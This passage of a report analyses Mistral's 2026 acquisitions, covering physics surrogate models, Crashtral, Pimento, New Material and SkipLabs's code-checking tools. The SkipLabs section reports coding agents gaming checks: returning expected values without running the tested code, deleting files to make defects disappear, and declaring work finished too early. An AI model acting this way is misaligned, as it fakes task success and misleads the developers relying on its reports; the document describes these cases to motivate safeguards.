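| 484 | 484 designs | 538 designs | 968 designs |
| 112 | 112 designs | 124 designs | 224 designs |
| 0, using an existing archive | Immediately | Immediately | Immediately |

Simulating 2,000 designs at $2,000 each would cost $4 million. Building the 484-simulation surrogate and checking 10% of the designs would cost about $1.37 million. A company with only 200 designs to test would lose money on the same surrogate.

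The last row shows why large manufacturers are attractive customers. They have already paid for decades of simulations. Those old results may come from different meshes or solver settings, though, so an archive is rarely as useful as a dataset made for the purpose. The break-even calculation also assumes that a prediction is as good as a simulation, which favors the surrogate, but it leaves out the value of getting answers sooner.

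### Where surrogates fail

A surrogate is most reliable on designs that resemble its training data. All the cars in DrivAerML are variations on one model, and Alkin and colleagues divided them at random between training and testing. The SUV data are similarly narrow, since their designers aimed to change the vehicle's height by no more than 150 millimetres in either direction and its ground clearance by no more than 30. The published errors are therefore a good guide to accuracy on a new variant of a familiar car, but a very poor one for a pick-up truck or an open-top sports car.

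The model failed in some cases even within these limits. Most of the SUVs with an estate body had lift forces below −200 newtons, so the air pushed them down onto the road. A few had much higher values, up to about +100 newtons, and the model made larger errors on them because its training data included few such cases.

Performance also fell sharply when Emmi's researchers changed only the mesh and not the aircraft. They had trained the model on meshes that the solver had refined around shock waves and other sharp features. Engineers with a new design don't have such a mesh, because they don't yet know where those features will be. Retraining with simple CAD meshes as input largely solved the problem.

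Differences in physical conditions can also be an obstacle. Shock waves appeared in the simulations at 85% of the speed of sound but not at 50%, and a single model trained on both speeds did no better than two separate ones. Mixing data from full-size and quarter-size SUVs made training unstable.

One test on DrivAerML suggests that AB-UPT can handle small departures from its training data. Although 20% of the test cars had drag forces outside the training range, the model's error for surface pressure was 3.76%, practically the same as with random test cars. However, this average over all the test cars could hide worse results for the unusual ones.

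Automatic design searches make these weaknesses more dangerous. A program that tries 10,000 shapes and keeps the one with the lowest predicted drag will tend to pick a shape whose drag the surrogate underestimates. AB-UPT's output includes no estimate of its error, so the engineer gets no warning. Engineers should therefore run the solver on the winning designs, not just on a random sample.

Checking the surrogate against the solver also has limits, because the surrogate was trained on the solver's output and inherits its approximations of turbulence. Only a wind tunnel or a road test will reveal any errors they share.

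### What Mistral wants from Emmi

Mistral plans to combine Emmi's models with AI agents that operate engineering software. An engineer would state the goal, such as a lighter part that can still carry a certain load. The agent would then change the CAD drawing, run simulations, read the results and try again. The engineer would check the outcome.

*AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes a test of this idea with conventional simulation software. The agents ran on Mistral Large 4, Mistral's largest model, and on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot. One task was to redesign a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. In one part of the test, each agent could run at most 14 simulations.

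Slow simulations made the agents more expensive to run. Language model developers usually store the conversation so far in a temporary cache, which makes the next request cheaper. But the cache expired while the agent waited hours for a simulation, so rereading the conversation cost full price. In one run, the six requests that followed simulations accounted for two-thirds of the cost. A surrogate that returns results in seconds would avoid this and let the agent try far more than 14 designs. This is probably the best technical argument for combining Emmi and Mistral.

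Digital twins are another planned product. These are virtual models of working machines, such as turbines, that stay up to date with sensor data. Operators could use them to predict breakdowns or test new settings without stopping the machine. Ordinary solvers are too slow to keep up with live data, so a digital twin with detailed physics more or less requires a surrogate.

Mistral's *Physics AI research that's shaping the industry* (2026) lists Emmi's work on turbulence in fusion reactors, industrial reactors full of moving particles, and wings moving at close to the speed of sound. Mistral says the same class of model works in all these fields after retraining on the relevant physics. That retraining can still require a customer to pay for a new set of simulations.

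Mistral named ASML, Airbus, Safran and Siemens Energy as partners when it introduced its physics AI business in May. By December, it said ten leading industrial companies had chosen it for engineering work during 2026. These are Mistral's own descriptions, and a partner does not necessarily use Emmi's models.

### What the work with ASML achieved

Mistral's best-documented industrial results come from its shareholder ASML. Reuters reported in May that ASML's machines use Mistral's vision models to detect defects in the patterns they print on silicon wafers. Mistral said this cut diagnosis time from hours to eight minutes. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, told shareholders in April, "You just save 10 hours of downtime on very expensive equipment."

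In June, ASML (2026) reported more modest results from early pilots, in which AI found certain errors in parts of the company's machines more than 70% faster than before and as accurately as engineers. Cutting ten hours to eight minutes would be a reduction of almost 99%, while a 70% reduction would leave three hours. The figures may describe different tasks, since Reuters wrote about images and ASML about error logs and service records. ASML's figure is the safer guide to typical performance because the company limited it to certain errors and said it came from pilots.

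Neither result shows what Emmi's technology can do. Dassen spoke a month before the acquisition, and finding a fault in logs or images doesn't require simulating airflow or heat. Mistral (2026) described its first projects with ASML in April as log analysis, software reliability and technical documentation. But the results do show that ASML, a demanding manufacturer, was willing to let Mistral work on its machines, which should make it easier to sell Emmi's models there.

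### What Mistral has released since May

For several months after the deal, most of the news was about people and partnerships. Mistral's *Hallo, Deutschland!* (2026) announced a Munich office in September with research teams for physics AI and industrial AI. In October, Mistral and NVIDIA agreed to develop public benchmarks and open datasets for physics models, as well as tests of agents that use engineering tools. The announcement quoted Neil Ashton, Mistral's vice president of computational engineering and the lead author of the DrivAerML dataset, on which Emmi had tested AB-UPT. Good benchmarks would help customers compare suppliers, but Mistral and NVIDIA are not neutral because they both sell the technology.

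On 3 December Mistral presented Mistral Crash Dynamics, or Crashtral, its first foundation model for physics. A foundation model is a large model trained once on broad data that others can adapt to their own tasks. Crashtral predicts in seconds how a car's structure deforms in a frontal collision. A conventional crash simulation takes hours on hundreds or thousands of processor cores, and up to 24 hours for the most detailed car models.

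Crashtral learned from 40,000 simulations of eight vehicles. Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, about 170 times as many as AB-UPT. The outcome of a crash depends on the parts inside a car and how they are joined, so the model divides the vehicle into parts and small patches and represents every weld and joint. This reduces a mesh of millions of points to a few thousand units that a transformer can compare. Separate sections of the model then predict the movement of each part, the stress in the material and the displacement of each point.

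Emmi's staff very likely contributed to Crashtral. When Mistral announced the acquisition, Brandstetter named car safety testing as one of the problems Emmi had been working on. Crashtral also compresses a huge mesh into a few thousand units, an idea similar to AB-UPT's anchors.

A foundation model could lower the break-even point calculated above. Mistral has paid for the 40,000 simulations, and a car maker needs only enough of its own to adapt the model. In one test, on a finer mesh than any in the training data, Crashtral needed one-eighteenth as much data as a model trained from scratch. At that ratio, the earlier example would need 27 simulations instead of 484, and the surrogate would break even after about 30 designs with 10% of them checked. The ratio comes from one crash test and may not hold for other cars or other kinds of physics.

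Mistral describes Crashtral's accuracy as "millimeter-scale", which is vague. In *CarCrashNet* (2026), an outside benchmark for crash models, the best model had a typical error of about 33 millimetres on a Dodge Neon over the whole crash, and 51 millimetres at the end. The data are different, so this does not show that Crashtral is better, but an error of a few millimetres on an unfamiliar car would be impressive.

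Eight vehicles is also a small sample for learning about cars in general, even with an average of 5,000 simulations each. Crashtral covers only frontal impacts, and it predicts what happens to the car's structure, but safety engineers also need to know what happens to the people inside.

Car makers have begun to test Crashtral on their own designs. Faisal (2026), in *Mistral Unveils Crashtral, a Physics AI That Simulates Car Crashes in Seconds*, reported that Stellantis was trying it on its own crash data, and Le Monde Informatique's *BMW s'appuie sur Mistral pour simuler ses crash tests* reported that BMW was working with Mistral on crash simulations. The model is still an early preview, but Mistral plans to release the weights in January 2027. Outside researchers will then be able to test it on vehicles that were not in its training data.

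## Pimento and New Material: teams that build products and customer tools

Mistral's third and fourth purchases brought in people who design software for its users. Pimento, a Paris start-up, made a tool for producing advertisements. New Material is a studio that designs AI tools for companies. Mistral planned to have Pimento's staff work on Vibe, the assistant it sells to everyone, and New Material's staff work on projects for individual customers.

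### From mood boards to advertisements

Florent Facq and Tomás Yany founded Pimento in October 2022. Yany had worked at Apple on AI for the iPhone and then at Nabla, a health start-up. Facq had led the team behind Pass Culture, a French government app that gives teenagers money to spend on books, concerts and classes. The app had more than three million users by late 2023, so Facq had experience building software for non-technical users.

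Pimento's first product was a tool for making mood boards, the collections of images that designers use to agree on the look of a project. The founders had spent several months interviewing people who produce films, games and marketing campaigns. They divided the work into having the idea, producing the material and distributing it. Adobe, Figma and many start-ups were already selling AI tools for production, and distribution was crowded too, so Pimento began with ideas, according to French Tech Journal's *Seed Of The Week*. Facq gave the example of a team that agrees on a "minimalist" design, works for two weeks and then finds that everyone meant something different.

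The 2023 version worked like this:

1. A team entered its brief, a short description of the project, and added images it liked, such as photographs or existing brand material.
2. Pimento made a copy of its image model for that customer and trained it on those images, so that the results would have the right colours, shapes and mood.
3. The model generated pictures for the team to discuss.
4. If the team liked a cartoon cat but not its eyes, it could change only the eyes. Edits like this also trained the model further.

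Pimento had five staff at the time. It raised €3 million that December from the French venture firm Partech, the American investor Cygni Capital and a group of business angels, as announced in Partech's *Pimento Secures €3M Funding to Harness AI for Enhancing Creativity* (2023).

By 2026 Pimento was selling finished advertisements. A marketing team could start with a vague idea, and an AI tool called Pix would ask questions until it had enough information to produce a slogan or an image. Pix could also turn the result into video banners and Instagram stories, according to Paquette and Rees (2026), in *Mistral AI boucle le rachat d’une start-up spécialisée dans la pub*. The software used the customer's brand identity and campaign data as well as the brief. Finished advertisements are probably easier to sell than ideas, but selling them put Pimento in the crowded production market that its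 founders had avoided at first.

Pimento claimed on its website to have more than 180 brands as customers. Its operating income in 2025 was €730,000, or about €4,000 per brand if all of them were paying that year. It made a net loss of almost €650,000, so its costs were nearly twice its income.

### An advertising business or an acqui-hire?

Mistral confirmed the purchase to AFP on 21 September 2026, the day Paquette and Rees broke the story. Kitson interpreted the deal as an entry into online marketing, which fits what Pimento sold, but Mistral gave a different reason for it. Dina (2026), in *Mistral buys Paris adtech startup Pimento in its third acquisition of 2026*, reported that Pimento's staff would join Mistral's engineering and product teams to work on Vibe. Facq wrote on LinkedIn that they would focus on Vibe's user experience.

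A source close to the deal told Paquette and Rees that Mistral was more interested in the skills of Pimento's employees than in Pimento's customers. The source called Vibe "our" agent, so they presumably worked for Mistral. This makes the remark good evidence of Mistral's intentions, but not independent confirmation.

Pimento's low income also suggests an acqui-hire. It was less than 0.1% of the billion that Mistral hoped to reach by the end of the year, so Pimento's customers are unlikely to have been the attraction. In autumn 2026 Mistral's homepage promoted the company to energy companies, manufacturers, banks, governments and cybersecurity teams, but did not mention advertisers. The reported prices conflict, but none is large enough to suggest a major new line of business.

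Some of Pimento's advertising technology could still return as a feature of Vibe, which already generates images. Adding a feature would be a much smaller step than running an advertising platform, and marketing departments are obvious users for an office assistant.

Paquette and Rees described the future of Pimento's existing product as an open question, and the plans that Mistral and Facq announced for the staff did not answer it. If all the engineers work on Vibe, nobody will be left to develop the advertising tool, so it seems more likely to close gradually than to continue for long. Koyeb, by contrast, told its customers straight away which plans would continue. Pimento's customers have particular reason to want the same clarity because the company, at least in its early version, trained separate models on their brand images. They would need to know whether they could export their work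 and who would delete the rest.

### Vibe, the product Pimento's team joined

Mistral renamed Le Chat to Vibe on 28 May 2026, when it combined its assistant and its coding agent under one licence. Mistral's *Le Chat is now Vibe* lists three modes: Chat for questions and answers, Code for programmers, and Work for longer office tasks.

In Work Mode, a user might ask Vibe to catch up on a week's email, find the latest sales figures and draft a report. Vibe proposes a plan and waits for approval. It then collects what it needs through connectors, which link it to outside programs such as Outlook, SharePoint, Google Workspace and Slack. The user can watch each step, inspect its inputs and outputs, and edit the finished draft. Administrators decide what the agent may do, and users can schedule a task to run every day, week or month. Mistral's *Vibe gets to work* (2026) lists an individual Pro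 subscription at $14.99 a month and a team subscription at $24.99 per user. A free version is also available, and large companies negotiate their own terms.

Reviewers found a capable product that resembled its competitors in many ways. heise online's *Mistral Vibe* (2026) compared the connectors to those in Claude and ChatGPT, and reported the day after the launch that Vibe Code was not yet publicly available. TechRadar's *Mistral Vibe review* singled out a setting that stops Mistral from collecting usage data, because other large providers typically reserve that kind of control for enterprise customers.

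When assistants have similar features, ease of use matters more. Mistral plans to retire Chat mode, which will make ease of use harder to achieve because people who only want a quick answer will be moved into an interface built for long tasks. Mistral hasn't said exactly what Pimento's team will change, but some of the team's earlier work is clearly relevant.

Pix's questions are one example. An agent that misunderstands a request can spend a long time producing the wrong report. A good question can bring out something the user forgot to mention, while a plan helps only if the user notices the mistake in it. Mistral already has a version of this in the command-line version of Vibe's coding agent, which can ask multiple-choice questions while it works. Pimento might make such questions useful to people who don't write code.

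Pimento also let users correct one part of an image without starting again. Someone who dislikes one chart in a long report likewise wants to fix only that chart. In Pimento's media kit for its 2023 funding round, Boris Golden of Partech argued that people had come to rely on chat and prompts mainly because they lacked better alternatives. Golden was promoting an investment, but his point was reasonable, and users need more than a text box to work with an agent that runs for an hour at a time.

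By early December, the deal was only 11 weeks old, so any improvements from Pimento's staff would be hard to distinguish from work already under way.

### New Material and Solutions Design

New Material announced in October 2026 that it was joining Mistral. The studio claims six years of experience in fields including cars, retail, law and health. Its staff are to form a new team called Solutions Design, which will design and build tools with Mistral's customers, according to FrenchWeb. Neither the price nor the number of staff was disclosed.

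Design here includes watching how employees do a job, working out which parts a model could take over, and deciding what the software should show them and when. The tool also has to fit in with the programs they already use.

Mistral had been sending teams to customers before the deal. Mistral's *Services* describes a process that begins with choosing a task where AI would bring a measurable benefit. The team then adapts a model, builds an application around it, and connects the application to the customer's systems. In August 2026, Mistral listed four roles on these teams:

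- deployment strategists, who manage the project from start to finish
- applied AI engineers, who build the application
- applied AI scientists, who handle the more advanced technical problems
- deployment engineers, who keep the application running and secure

The list included no designers. Engineers may have done some of the design work, but New Material seems to fill a gap.

Such projects can produce modest but useful results. Mistral says on a sales page that an agent for Cisco's customer experience department cut the time to prepare contract renewal proposals by 20%. In a team of more than 25,000 people, that could save a lot of work. The same page claims that 95% of AI initiatives stall or fail to deliver value because they don't address the organisation's complexities. Mistral sells help with this problem, so the figure deserves some caution.

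### How a model becomes a tool for lawyers

FrenchWeb used the example of a legal department to explain the difference between a model and a working tool. A model can summarise a contract in seconds. But a manufacturer's lawyer might want to know which supplier contracts allow the company to cancel if deliveries are late. Answering that means checking many contracts, and a wrong answer could be expensive.

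First, the tool has to find the contracts. They may be in a database, a shared folder and years of email attachments, and some may be scans. The tool extracts the text, divides it into clauses and builds an index. When the lawyer asks a question, the tool searches the index for relevant clauses and gives the best matches to the model. If the search misses a contract, the model can't use it in the answer.

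Small error rates matter here. If 40 contracts contain a relevant clause and the search has a 95% chance of finding each one, it will miss two on average. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding all 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. A well-designed tool would therefore show which folders it searched and list the contracts where it found nothing, so the lawyer can check them.

The tool also has to enforce access rights. A junior lawyer may be allowed to see supplier contracts but not the papers for a secret merger. The software should exclude documents the user isn't allowed to see before the model reads anything, because even a vague summary could reveal the merger. It should check permissions for each request, since people change jobs and projects.

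Next, the lawyer has to be able to trace the answer to its source. The software can label every passage with its document, version and clause number, and require the model to attach those labels to its statements. An ordinary program can then check that any quoted words appear in the clause, and the lawyer can click on the reference to read the original. These checks catch invented quotations but not misreadings. For example, clause 14 might allow cancellation for late delivery while clause 22 makes an exception for custom parts. A model that received only clause 14 would give the wrong answer even though it cited the clause accurately.

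If the supplier sends back an edited contract, conventional software can compare the two versions and reliably list every change, including punctuation. The model is more useful for explaining which changes matter, such as a notice period that has grown from 30 days to 60. The two work better together, because a model alone might miss a small edit, and the important change would be hard to spot in a bare list.

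Finally, the tool can suggest new wording, but it should change the contract only after an authorised lawyer accepts the suggestion, and it should record who accepted which version. If the lawyer has to approve every comma, they will soon start approving changes without reading them. The design therefore also has to specify which changes need careful review, and by whom.

FrenchWeb pointed out that even a tool that does all this can lose some of its value if the lawyer has to switch between programs and copy everything across.

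Vibe already handles some of this work. The table compares the features in Mistral's May announcement with what the imaginary legal department would need.

| Need | What Vibe offered in May 2026 | What the legal department would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Finding documents | Search across office programs and custom connectors | A connection to its contract database, and a rule for identifying the signed version |
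| Access rights | Permissions set by administrators | Restrictions for individual cases, such as a merger |
| Tracing an answer | A visible record of each step | A link from each statement to the exact clause |
| Comparing versions | A view of changes to code | An equivalent for contracts that ranks changes by importance |
| Human approval | Approval of the plan before work starts | Approval of each important change by the right lawyer |

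A small company might manage with the middle column, but a large one with thousands of contracts would probably need Solutions Design.

### From one customer's problem to a shared feature

Solutions Design is supposed to report customers' needs to Mistral's product teams, because building everything in the right-hand column separately for each customer would be wasteful. If a legal department, a bank and a hospital all want to see which documents support an answer, Mistral can build that feature once and offer it to everyone.

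Suppose the legal tool takes 20 weeks of work for each customer, including eight weeks on the links between answers and clauses. A shared version of the links would take 24 weeks to build, because it must handle many kinds of documents, plus one week to set up for each customer. It would save time only with four or more customers. For four, the shared version would take 28 weeks instead of 32, but for three it would take 27 instead of 24.

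For ten customers, work on the whole tool falls from 200 weeks to 154. But each new customer still needs 13 weeks, so this one feature cannot reduce the work by more than 35%. To save more, Mistral would have to keep finding other parts that customers have in common.

Mistral had done something similar before it bought New Material. Vibe's remote coding sessions, which Mistral opened to everyone in April, began as an in-house tool. In this case, the first customers were Mistral's own developers, so it was easy to learn what they needed.

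Crashtral, Mistral's model for simulating car crashes, may be another example. Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) lists crash simulation among the planned uses for the models it was developing with BMW. Just over six months later, Mistral presented a crash model that other car makers could adapt. The timing suggests that a customer's need influenced the product, although Emmi's researchers had their own interest in car safety and might have built it anyway.

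Part of FrenchWeb's example already exists. In August, Mistral AI introduced Agentic Search, which helps AI systems navigate long documents and verify information in them. Solutions Design could use it in customer projects and report where it falls short.

Confidentiality limits how much of a custom project Mistral can reuse. The company promises customers that the intelligence they create with its tools is "uniquely yours". A method for linking answers to clauses is generic enough to share, unlike a model trained on a manufacturer's designs or a workflow that gives a bank an advantage over its rivals. The most valuable parts of a custom project may therefore be the hardest to turn into a product.

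### Why custom work is hard to expand

Mistral can sell another Vibe subscription with very little extra work, but to build another custom tool, its staff must interview employees, connect systems and test the result, then repeat much of that work for the next customer. Revenue from services therefore grows only about as fast as the number of staff.

New Material's headcount is undisclosed, so its capacity is unknown. If it had ten designers and each project took two of them three months, the team could complete 20 projects a year. Mistral had more than 100 enterprise customers in February and advertises more than 100 custom models in production. A team of that size would have to focus on the largest contracts or spend much of its time making templates that other Mistral staff could use.

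Customers can take over some of the work. Mistral's *Your domain expertise. Your custom models. In your control* says the company has set up more than ten AI laboratories with customers, aiming to make them independent in the long term. That would free Mistral's staff for new projects, but some customers may prefer to keep working with them. An Airbus executive quoted on Mistral's homepage praises the "made-to-measure support of Mistral experts" alongside its models, and that support requires staff.

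## SkipLabs: checking code written by AI agents

Mistral's fifth acquisition was SkipLabs, a Paris start-up of programming language specialists. On 6 November 2026, Le Monde Informatique reported that the start-up's six engineers were joining Mistral to form a team called Language. The team will build tools that validate and test AI-generated code before developers receive it, according to LeMagIT's *IA agentique et programmation réactive* (2026).

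AI-written code can look right and still be wrong. A human programmer can investigate a vague error message and decide what to change, but an agent working alone needs a report precise enough to act on. It also needs the report quickly, because it may revise its code dozens of times during one task.

### From Hack to Skipper

Julien Verlaguet, who founded SkipLabs in 2022, is best known for creating the programming language Hack at Facebook, now Meta. He told Tech Lead Journal, in *Creator of Meta's Hack*, that the project grew out of a search for security flaws in about 2011. Most of Facebook's logic was in PHP, which doesn't require programmers to state what kind of data each piece of code handles. When many components had a function named "render" and a line of PHP called it, his team's software couldn't tell which one would run. Hack added optional labels, called types, that state the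 kind of data. Meta now has more than 100 million lines of Hack code.

While designing Hack's type checker, Verlaguet wanted it to react faster to changes. That goal led to another language, Skip, which "skips" calculations it has already done, according to Amplify Partners' *How SkipLabs is building React for the backend*. Skip never caught on inside Facebook, and Verlaguet left. Amplify, a venture capital firm, later led SkipLabs's $8 million seed round, which also included Tapestry VC and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist.

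SkipLabs had two products when Mistral bought it. The first was Skip, an open-source framework for building backend services, the parts of an application that run on a server. Amplify gives the example of an app that shows which of your friends are in a certain apartment. The list has to change when someone walks in or when two people stop being friends. Normally, a programmer has to write code for each of these events and may forget one. With Skip, the programmer writes the rule once, and the framework updates the list whenever the underlying data changes.

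The second product, Skipper, was a coding agent that SkipLabs launched on 1 June 2026. A developer describes a backend service in ordinary language, and Skipper writes a specification, the code and the tests, then runs the result. The New Stack's *This coding agent doesn’t want your feedback* (2026) reports that Skipper tries up to eight times to fix code that fails its type checks. The developer can read the code but can't edit it without leaving SkipLabs's system. Verlaguet admitted that this was "a huge ask" and that most developers would refuse.

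SkipLabs claimed that Skipper's programs passed more than 90% of its tests, against 20% for Anthropic's Claude Code, according to daily.dev's *Where are the guardrails everyone promised for AI?*. The comparison favoured Skipper because SkipLabs chose tasks of the kind Skipper was designed for and gave Claude Code a single prompt, without the usual back-and-forth with a developer. Verlaguet said that Claude Code's main fault was declaring its work finished too early, and that it would eventually reach the right solution with more guidance.

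Skipper used Anthropic's Claude Opus by default. "We treat the models as a commodity," Verlaguet told The New Stack. Skipper could already switch between models, so Mistral should be able to substitute its own fairly easily.

### How an agent corrects its own code

Most systems of this kind follow a similar loop. The steps below are in roughly the same order as in *LLMLOOP* (2026), a research system that repairs code in several stages.

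1. The agent writes or edits some code.
2. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, or a type checker examines it.
3. If there is an error, the tool returns the file, the line number and the reason to the agent. A useful report might state that line 42 passes text to a function that expects a number.
4. The agent revises the code and the check runs again, until the code passes or the agent reaches its limit of attempts.
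5. The project's tests run the code on sample inputs, and any failures go back to the agent.
6. A static analyser looks for other weaknesses, such as variables that nothing uses. If the agent changes the code in response, the tests should run again, because fixing one problem can cause another.

LLMLOOP's model also writes extra tests. The system checks their quality with mutation analysis, which makes small deliberate changes to the code. Tests that still pass when the code is broken are too weak.

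Compilers and type checkers already produce much of the information an agent needs. Zhang (2025) pointed out in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* that these tools work out which function a name refers to and where else the program uses it, but present the results through interfaces designed for people. Part of the Language team's job is to make such results more useful to agents.

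### Type systems

Suppose an online shop adds a €5 delivery charge to the price of a book. If the price comes from a web form, it may arrive as the text "20" rather than the number 20. JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, would then join the 20 and the 5 instead of adding them, and the shop would charge the customer €205.

TypeScript is a version of JavaScript with types. A programmer can specify that a function for calculating a total accepts only numbers. If another part of the program passes it text, the type checker reports the mismatch before the program runs.

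But TypeScript's guarantees have gaps. By default, it assumes that the first item in a list of numbers is a number, even though the list might be empty. A type system without such gaps is called sound. SkipLabs wrote a sound version of TypeScript, SKJS, which accepts the same syntax but is much stricter about how programs store and change data. Verlaguet said that people would find it painful to use and that SkipLabs had designed it for AI.

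### Static analysis

Static analysis means examining a program without running it. Type checking is one form, and SkipLabs was working on two others.

An analyser that uses abstract interpretation calculates with ranges of possible values instead of single ones. For example, a program might calculate a shop's average sale by dividing the day's revenue by the number of orders. If that number can be anything from 0 to 500, the analyser will report a possible division by zero, which a test with 30 orders would miss. This would be a false alarm if the program never calculates the average on a day without orders, for a reason too complicated for the analyser to detect.

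Reachability analysis finds the parts of a program that a change could affect. If an agent edits the delivery charge, the effects could reach order totals and invoices but probably not the login page. This analysis relies on accurate types, which is why Verlaguet considered soundness so important. If the analyser is wrong about what a line of code calls, it may overlook something the change has broken.

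### Why incremental checks are faster

An incremental checker saves its earlier results and records which files each result depended on. When a file changes, the checker repeats only the affected checks. Spreadsheets similarly recalculate only the cells that depend on the one you edited.

If a project has 1,000 files and each takes 5 milliseconds to check, a full check takes 5 seconds. When the agent edits one file that two others depend on, an incremental checker examines only those three files, which takes 15 milliseconds. Over 200 such rounds, full checks would take almost 17 minutes. The incremental checker would need about 8 seconds, including one full check at the start.

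An edit to a file that 600 others depend on could take 3 seconds to recheck. But if the edit changes how a function works but not the types it accepts or returns, the checker can stop after that file.

These figures match Verlaguet's own examples of good and bad performance, 15 milliseconds and 5 seconds. They leave out the time the model takes to write each revision, which makes a big difference to how much the agent gains:

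| Time the model needs to write | Round with a full check | Round with an incremental check | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 25 seconds | 20 seconds | 20% |
| 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 50% |
| 1 second | 6 seconds | 1 second | 83% |

The faster checker is only a modest improvement when the model is slow, but it becomes much more valuable as models speed up, which Verlaguet expects them to do.

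Skipping unaffected tests saves more time because tests take longer to run. If a project has 1,800 tests of one second each, running them one after another takes half an hour. If reachability analysis shows that a change can affect only 18 of them, the agent waits 18 seconds.

When SkipLabs launched Skipper, SKJS was not yet ready to be the default type checker, and Skipper could not yet update a running service without rebuilding it.

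### What the checks miss

A program can be consistent and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a shop takes 20% off a €100 coat, and the agent multiplies the price by 0.2 instead of 0.8. Both are numbers, so the type checker reports no error, and the coat sells for €20. A test would catch the mistake if someone had specified that the price should be €80. But if the same agent writes the test from the same misunderstanding, the test will pass.

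Verlaguet had a similar experience when he asked a coding agent to split the large file containing SkipLabs's own type checker into smaller ones without changing anything else. In one rarely used place, the agent replaced a union, which combines everything in two sets, with an intersection, which keeps only what they share, or the reverse (Verlaguet couldn't remember which). The tests all passed because they happened to use a case where both gave the same answer. A colleague spotted the change during code review.

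Agents can also make a test pass without solving the problem. Verlaguet said he had seen an agent return the expected value without running the code it was supposed to test. He recommends that the agent fixing the code not be allowed to edit the tests, and that a separate model with no other task judge whether a disputed test is correct. Reachability analysis can confirm that the test leads to the right code, but the call might sit behind a condition that is never true, so he would also add checks while the program runs.

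None of this helps if the specification is wrong. A developer who forgets to mention that refunds need a manager's approval may get a service that follows the instructions and pays refunds without it.

### Does feedback improve the code?

Compiler feedback helps models write code that compiles. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) gave 16 models 699 programming tasks in C. In the first experiment, each model had one attempt per task. In the second, it received any compiler errors and had up to five attempts. The share of programs that compiled rose by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. For Mistral 7B, an early small model from Mistral, it rose from 48.4% to 73.7%. Errors with clear messages, such as a missing bracket, fell the most.

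Getting the right program was harder. Kjellberg and colleagues checked the answers to three tasks by hand, 48 in each experiment. With the compiler, incorrect answers fell from 26 to 14, but fully correct ones rose only from 12 to 16, so most of the improvement was from incorrect to partly correct. The sample is small and many of the models are weak by current standards, but the result is what one would expect, since a compiler checks whether code follows the language's rules, not whether it does what was asked.

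Type checking had a smaller effect on agents working in large, existing projects. *Type Checking in Agentic Workflows* (2026), from the team behind Pyrefly, Meta's type checker for Python, describes two experiments. In Meta's own code, where most data had types, a checker raised the agents' success rate from about 80% to 84%. In open-source projects with few types, it made no meaningful difference, and agents sometimes turned to fixing unrelated errors. The two experiments also used different type checkers and models, so the types may not explain the whole difference. Checks after every edit worked best, while agents ignored the results of a single check at the end. This supports Verlaguet's emphasis on speed, since checking every edit is practical only if each check is quick.

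The most impressive recent results concern rules that an agent can't easily infer from the code. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects. Many broke a project's own rules, such as a ban on one part of the program using another. Three Claude models tried to repair each change five times alone and five times with reports from a commercial checker. The reports gave the problem's location and the goal of the repair, but not the solution. The table counts a repair only if the code compiled and kept the feature the change was meant to add.

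| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with reports | Cost alone | Cost with reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | $0.18 | $0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | $0.06 | $0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | $0.91 | $1.73 |

Sonnet with the reports repaired twice as many changes as the much more expensive Fable without them. This should interest Mistral, whose models are often cheaper but less capable than the leading American ones. However, Wynter's company sells the checker. The checker detected all 31 planted defects, while nine free analysis tools together found only eight, but a real project will contain problems that no checker has a rule for.

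Without any reports, the models repaired defects that were visible in the code in at least 14 of 15 attempts. One example is a renamed function that other files still called by its old name. An ordinary type checker would catch many defects of this kind, so it may help a strong model less than a weak one.

Wynter also found that agents often removed a defect by deleting the new file that contained it. Fable did this in 44 of 125 runs when it worked alone. The checker normally warned the agent if a file had disappeared, and with that warning Fable deleted no files. When Wynter switched the warning off, Fable deleted files in 17 runs. An automatic check therefore has to confirm that the code still does what it should, as well as look for defects.

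Feedback can also mislead an agent. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Stiévenart (2026) found that when an analyser's warning conflicted with the task, models tended to follow the warning and break the program. He recommended filtering out such warnings first.

Some of the published gains may come from giving the model more attempts. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and Treude, 2025), up to ten rounds of feedback cut GPT-4o's security issues from over 40% to 13% and its reliability warnings from over 50% to 11%. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared a feedback loop with a simpler method that had the same computing budget, in which the model wrote several independent answers and a program used an analyser to help pick the best. The feedback loop was clearly better only on the number of issues the analyser itself counted. On one popular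 set of programming problems, it lowered the strongest models' correctness by up to 9.94 percentage points, although this did not happen on newer problems that the models could not have seen in training.

Kadam's result weakens the case for feedback loops more than the case for buying SkipLabs, because choosing among several answers also requires a checker. With a fast checker, comparing many answers takes less time.

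### What Mistral can do that SkipLabs could not

SkipLabs used other companies' models through an API, so it could check code only after a model had written it. Mistral controls its own models, so it could put the checks inside them. Le Monde Informatique reported that Mistral wants to build more checks into the generation process.

One way to check AI-written code is to prevent type errors as the model writes. At each step, a program blocks any choice that could not lead to code with valid types. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), this reduced compiler errors by 74.8% on one set of problems and 56.0% on another. Enforcing only the programming language's syntax would have reduced them by at most 9.0% and 4.8%.

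Mistral could also use the checker during training. Zhang proposed rewarding a model when its edits remove errors and penalising it when they cause new ones. Training can involve a huge number of attempts, so a checker that responds in milliseconds would save a lot of computing time. The code could run in Koyeb's sandboxes.

Mistral has not disclosed what it paid for SkipLabs, which products will use the technology or when they will be available. Vibe's coding agent is the obvious candidate, but SKJS would be awkward to add in its current form because it works only with TypeScript and restricts which libraries a program can use, while Vibe's customers have existing projects in many languages. The engineers' experience will probably be more useful to Mistral than their finished software. Mistral has also not said what will happen to Skipper, whose users agreed to let SkipLabs's tools maintain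 code that is hard to edit by hand.

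## What Mistral paid, and how it paid in cash and shares

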